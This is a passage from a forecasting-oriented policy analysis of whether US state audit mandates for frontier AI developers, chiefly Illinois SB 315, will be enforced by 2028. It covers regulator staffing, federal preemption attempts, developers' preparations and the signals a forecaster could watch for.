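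| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | – | – |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | – | – |

#### What the lack of penalties is worth as evidence

Penalties usually take time, so their absence in the first year shouldn't change a forecast much. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70 percent chance that a regulator will enforce a law actively. Suppose also that an active regulator has a 90 percent chance of imposing no penalty in its first year, and a passive one has a 99 percent chance. After a year with no penalty, the forecaster should lower the estimate only to about 68 percent.

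Silence after an obvious breach is much stronger evidence that a regulator is passive. If an active regulator would leave such a breach unpunished for three years 30 percent of the time, and a passive one 95 percent of the time, the same forecaster's confidence that the regulator is active should drop from 70 percent to about 42 percent. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two cases would remain under most reasonable alternatives.

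Europe's platforms published their first audits before the Commission had fined any of them, which supports this reading. A credible threat of a fine may be enough to make companies publish an audit, but it evidently didn't make these audits thorough.

### Do the regulators have the people?

In Illinois, large developers will share the emergency management agency's costs of administering the law, so the agency won't depend on the state's general budget for this work. If the agency spent $2.5 million a year on ten specialists and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000.

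Finding the ten specialists would be harder than paying for them. In that example they would cost $250,000 each, about half of METR's top advertised salary, and even METR can't hire enough people. The fee goes towards the agency's costs, so it may not pay for any lawyers in the attorney general's office.

Public figures on staff and budgets are scarce for California too. The complaint against OpenAI names eight state lawyers besides Bonta, which gives a rough idea of how many one large case needs. The Criterion AI, a minor news site, reports that Bonta has said he is "beefing up" his office's in-house AI expertise through a new programme, but it says the details are still emerging.

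The Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports under SB 53, has recruited a researcher who worked with Singer and colleagues on a report about how to carry out the law. Another of the report's writers went to Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group went to OpenAI. These are only three people, but California is competing with the companies for the same experts. The state also has to make basic decisions, such as how detailed a developer's framework must be and which incident reports to review first.

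The AI Office in Brussels has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. These steps should help a small staff find problems it would otherwise miss. New York's experience suggests that a regulator that only waits for complaints will miss a lot.

A shortage of staff is a better reason to doubt that audits will be good than to doubt that they will happen, because a missing audit is easier to detect than a weak one. An official in Illinois needs no technical knowledge to notice that a developer on the state's list has published no audit report. Noticing that a 60-page report avoided the hardest questions takes someone who understands frontier models and, preferably, has read the full version.

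### Could Washington override the Illinois law?

Federal preemption means that national law overrides state law. It could come from Congress or the courts, and the White House can encourage both.

#### Executive action

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and this one didn't deter states much. Six months later, they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois enacted its audit law the following month.

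The administration's later moves have mostly concerned other kinds of AI law. In July 2026 it made a proposal aimed at state rules it considered ideological. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal named Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Colorado had already repealed. In August the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images by filing a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in someone else's case.

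The department also set up an AI task force in November, but *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement, so a forecaster shouldn't count it as a move against state audit laws.

#### Lawsuits

xAI has been the most active challenger of state AI laws among the leading developers. Late in 2025 it sued to block a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, and in April 2026 it sued over Colorado's AI Act, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*. A district court turned down its request in the California case and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group, joined a brief supporting California.

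None of these suits concerns catastrophic risk or audits, but the California appeal could matter for both. xAI argues that forcing it to disclose facts about its products violates the First Amendment, and a developer could make much the same argument against publishing an audit report. If xAI won, the ruling wouldn't bind courts in Illinois, which is in a different federal circuit, but judges there could still find the reasoning persuasive.

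#### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered preemption several times without enacting it. Republicans made one attempt in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, was still in committee in the latest available record and will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it.

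Other proposals would add federal oversight. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The same day, Minnesota's attorney general announced that he had joined a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate AI development.

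Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. A Democratic Congress seems unlikely to override state laws without replacing them. But Trump would probably have to sign any bill, so the most likely deal combines some preemption with some federal rules.

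Such a deal could keep audits but delay them. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's audit rules on December 1, 2027, and barred Illinois from enforcing its own from that day. The Illinois audits would never start, and the federal audit duty would begin on December 1, 2028. A forecaster looking for reports at the end of December 2028 would probably find none, even though the country would have a stronger audit law than before.

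States may also weaken or tighten the rules. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) covers the latest proposal to tighten them. Displacement is the most serious of the three claims when judging whether the Illinois law will work as written, but it matters much less to whether large developers will face some legal duty to undergo audits.

### How far do the replies go?

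Supporters of the mandate can reply that companies often prepare before a deadline, and there are signs that they will here. Morrison Foerster advises developers to identify possible auditors before 2028 and to update the documents they wrote for California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* argues that the three states' laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models everywhere. Law firms sell such advice, so it is weak evidence that clients follow it. A developer could also prepare by removing the most demanding promises from its framework before an auditor reads it.

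Illinois's ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer says about complying with its own framework, so a developer that skipped its audit and claimed to be complying would risk a second violation. California's suit makes this threat more believable, since misleading assurances are a large part of the case. But the rule applies only to companies that make false claims, so a company that promised little and published a vague but accurate report would not violate it.

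The voluntary arrangements of 2026 are better evidence because they show what companies did. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about the risks of their internal agents, though no US law required it. Having done so, they would find it hard to claim in 2028 that an audit was impossible.

However, a company can withdraw voluntary access whenever the findings become inconvenient, and one that chooses its own terms may resist an auditor working under someone else's. The developers that volunteer are also the least likely to need a mandate, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how xAI would behave. xAI has gone to court over much lighter disclosure rules, but it has also agreed to testing by the US government and signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, so its lawsuits don't prove that it would refuse an audit.

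Together, the replies suggest that a wholesale refusal to publish audits is unlikely. They are much less reassuring about how thorough the audits will be or how a regulator will respond to a bad one.

### What would test the objection by the end of 2028?

A forecaster should estimate separately whether a law requiring audits will be in force in 2028 and whether, if one is, most of the developers it covers will publish an audit. Someone who gave the first a 75 percent chance and the second an 80 percent chance would put the chance of both at 60 percent. If Congress blocked the Illinois law, that would settle the first question but provide no evidence about the second.

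| What to look for | For the mandate | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's list of large developers, from 2027 | All the obvious candidates file, including xAI and Meta | A leading developer is missing and gives no reason |
| Safety frameworks in January 2028 | Promises at least as specific as in 2026 | "Will" becomes "may consider" |
| Audit reports by December 31, 2028 | Most listed developers have published one | Fewer than half have, and some have not hired an auditor |
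| Contents of the reports | Some describe a material deviation, and the redactions leave the reasoning clear | Short, uniformly favourable reports that skip the hardest subjects |
| A missing or misleading report | The attorney general acts within months | Everyone can see the breach and nothing happens |
| Auditors who criticise a client | The developer fixes the fault and keeps the auditor | The developer hires someone else |

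These observations deserve different weights. An audit report from Anthropic would barely count, since Anthropic already gives METR extensive access. A report from xAI would count for a lot, because the law would probably have changed what the company did. A report would also count for a lot if it came from a developer that had accepted outside scrutiny before but had to show its auditor more than it had ever shown METR.

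A lack of fines would be hard to interpret. The attorney general would have had little to punish if every listed developer had published a thorough report, but if two reports were missing, the lack of fines would suggest weak enforcement. Uniformly favourable reports would also be ambiguous, because they could reflect either compliance or lenient auditing. A forecaster could compare them with what METR, journalists or the courts had found at the same companies. It would be worrying if an auditor had passed a developer on a point where someone else had found a serious breach.

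Late reports at the end of 2028 should lower the forecaster's confidence less than an open refusal would, because the Act leaves a lot of room for delay. Outsiders may have to count the audits themselves, because Illinois's emergency management agency doesn't have to publish its first yearly report until January 1, 2029, and the Act requires that report to cover safety incidents and recommended changes to the law.
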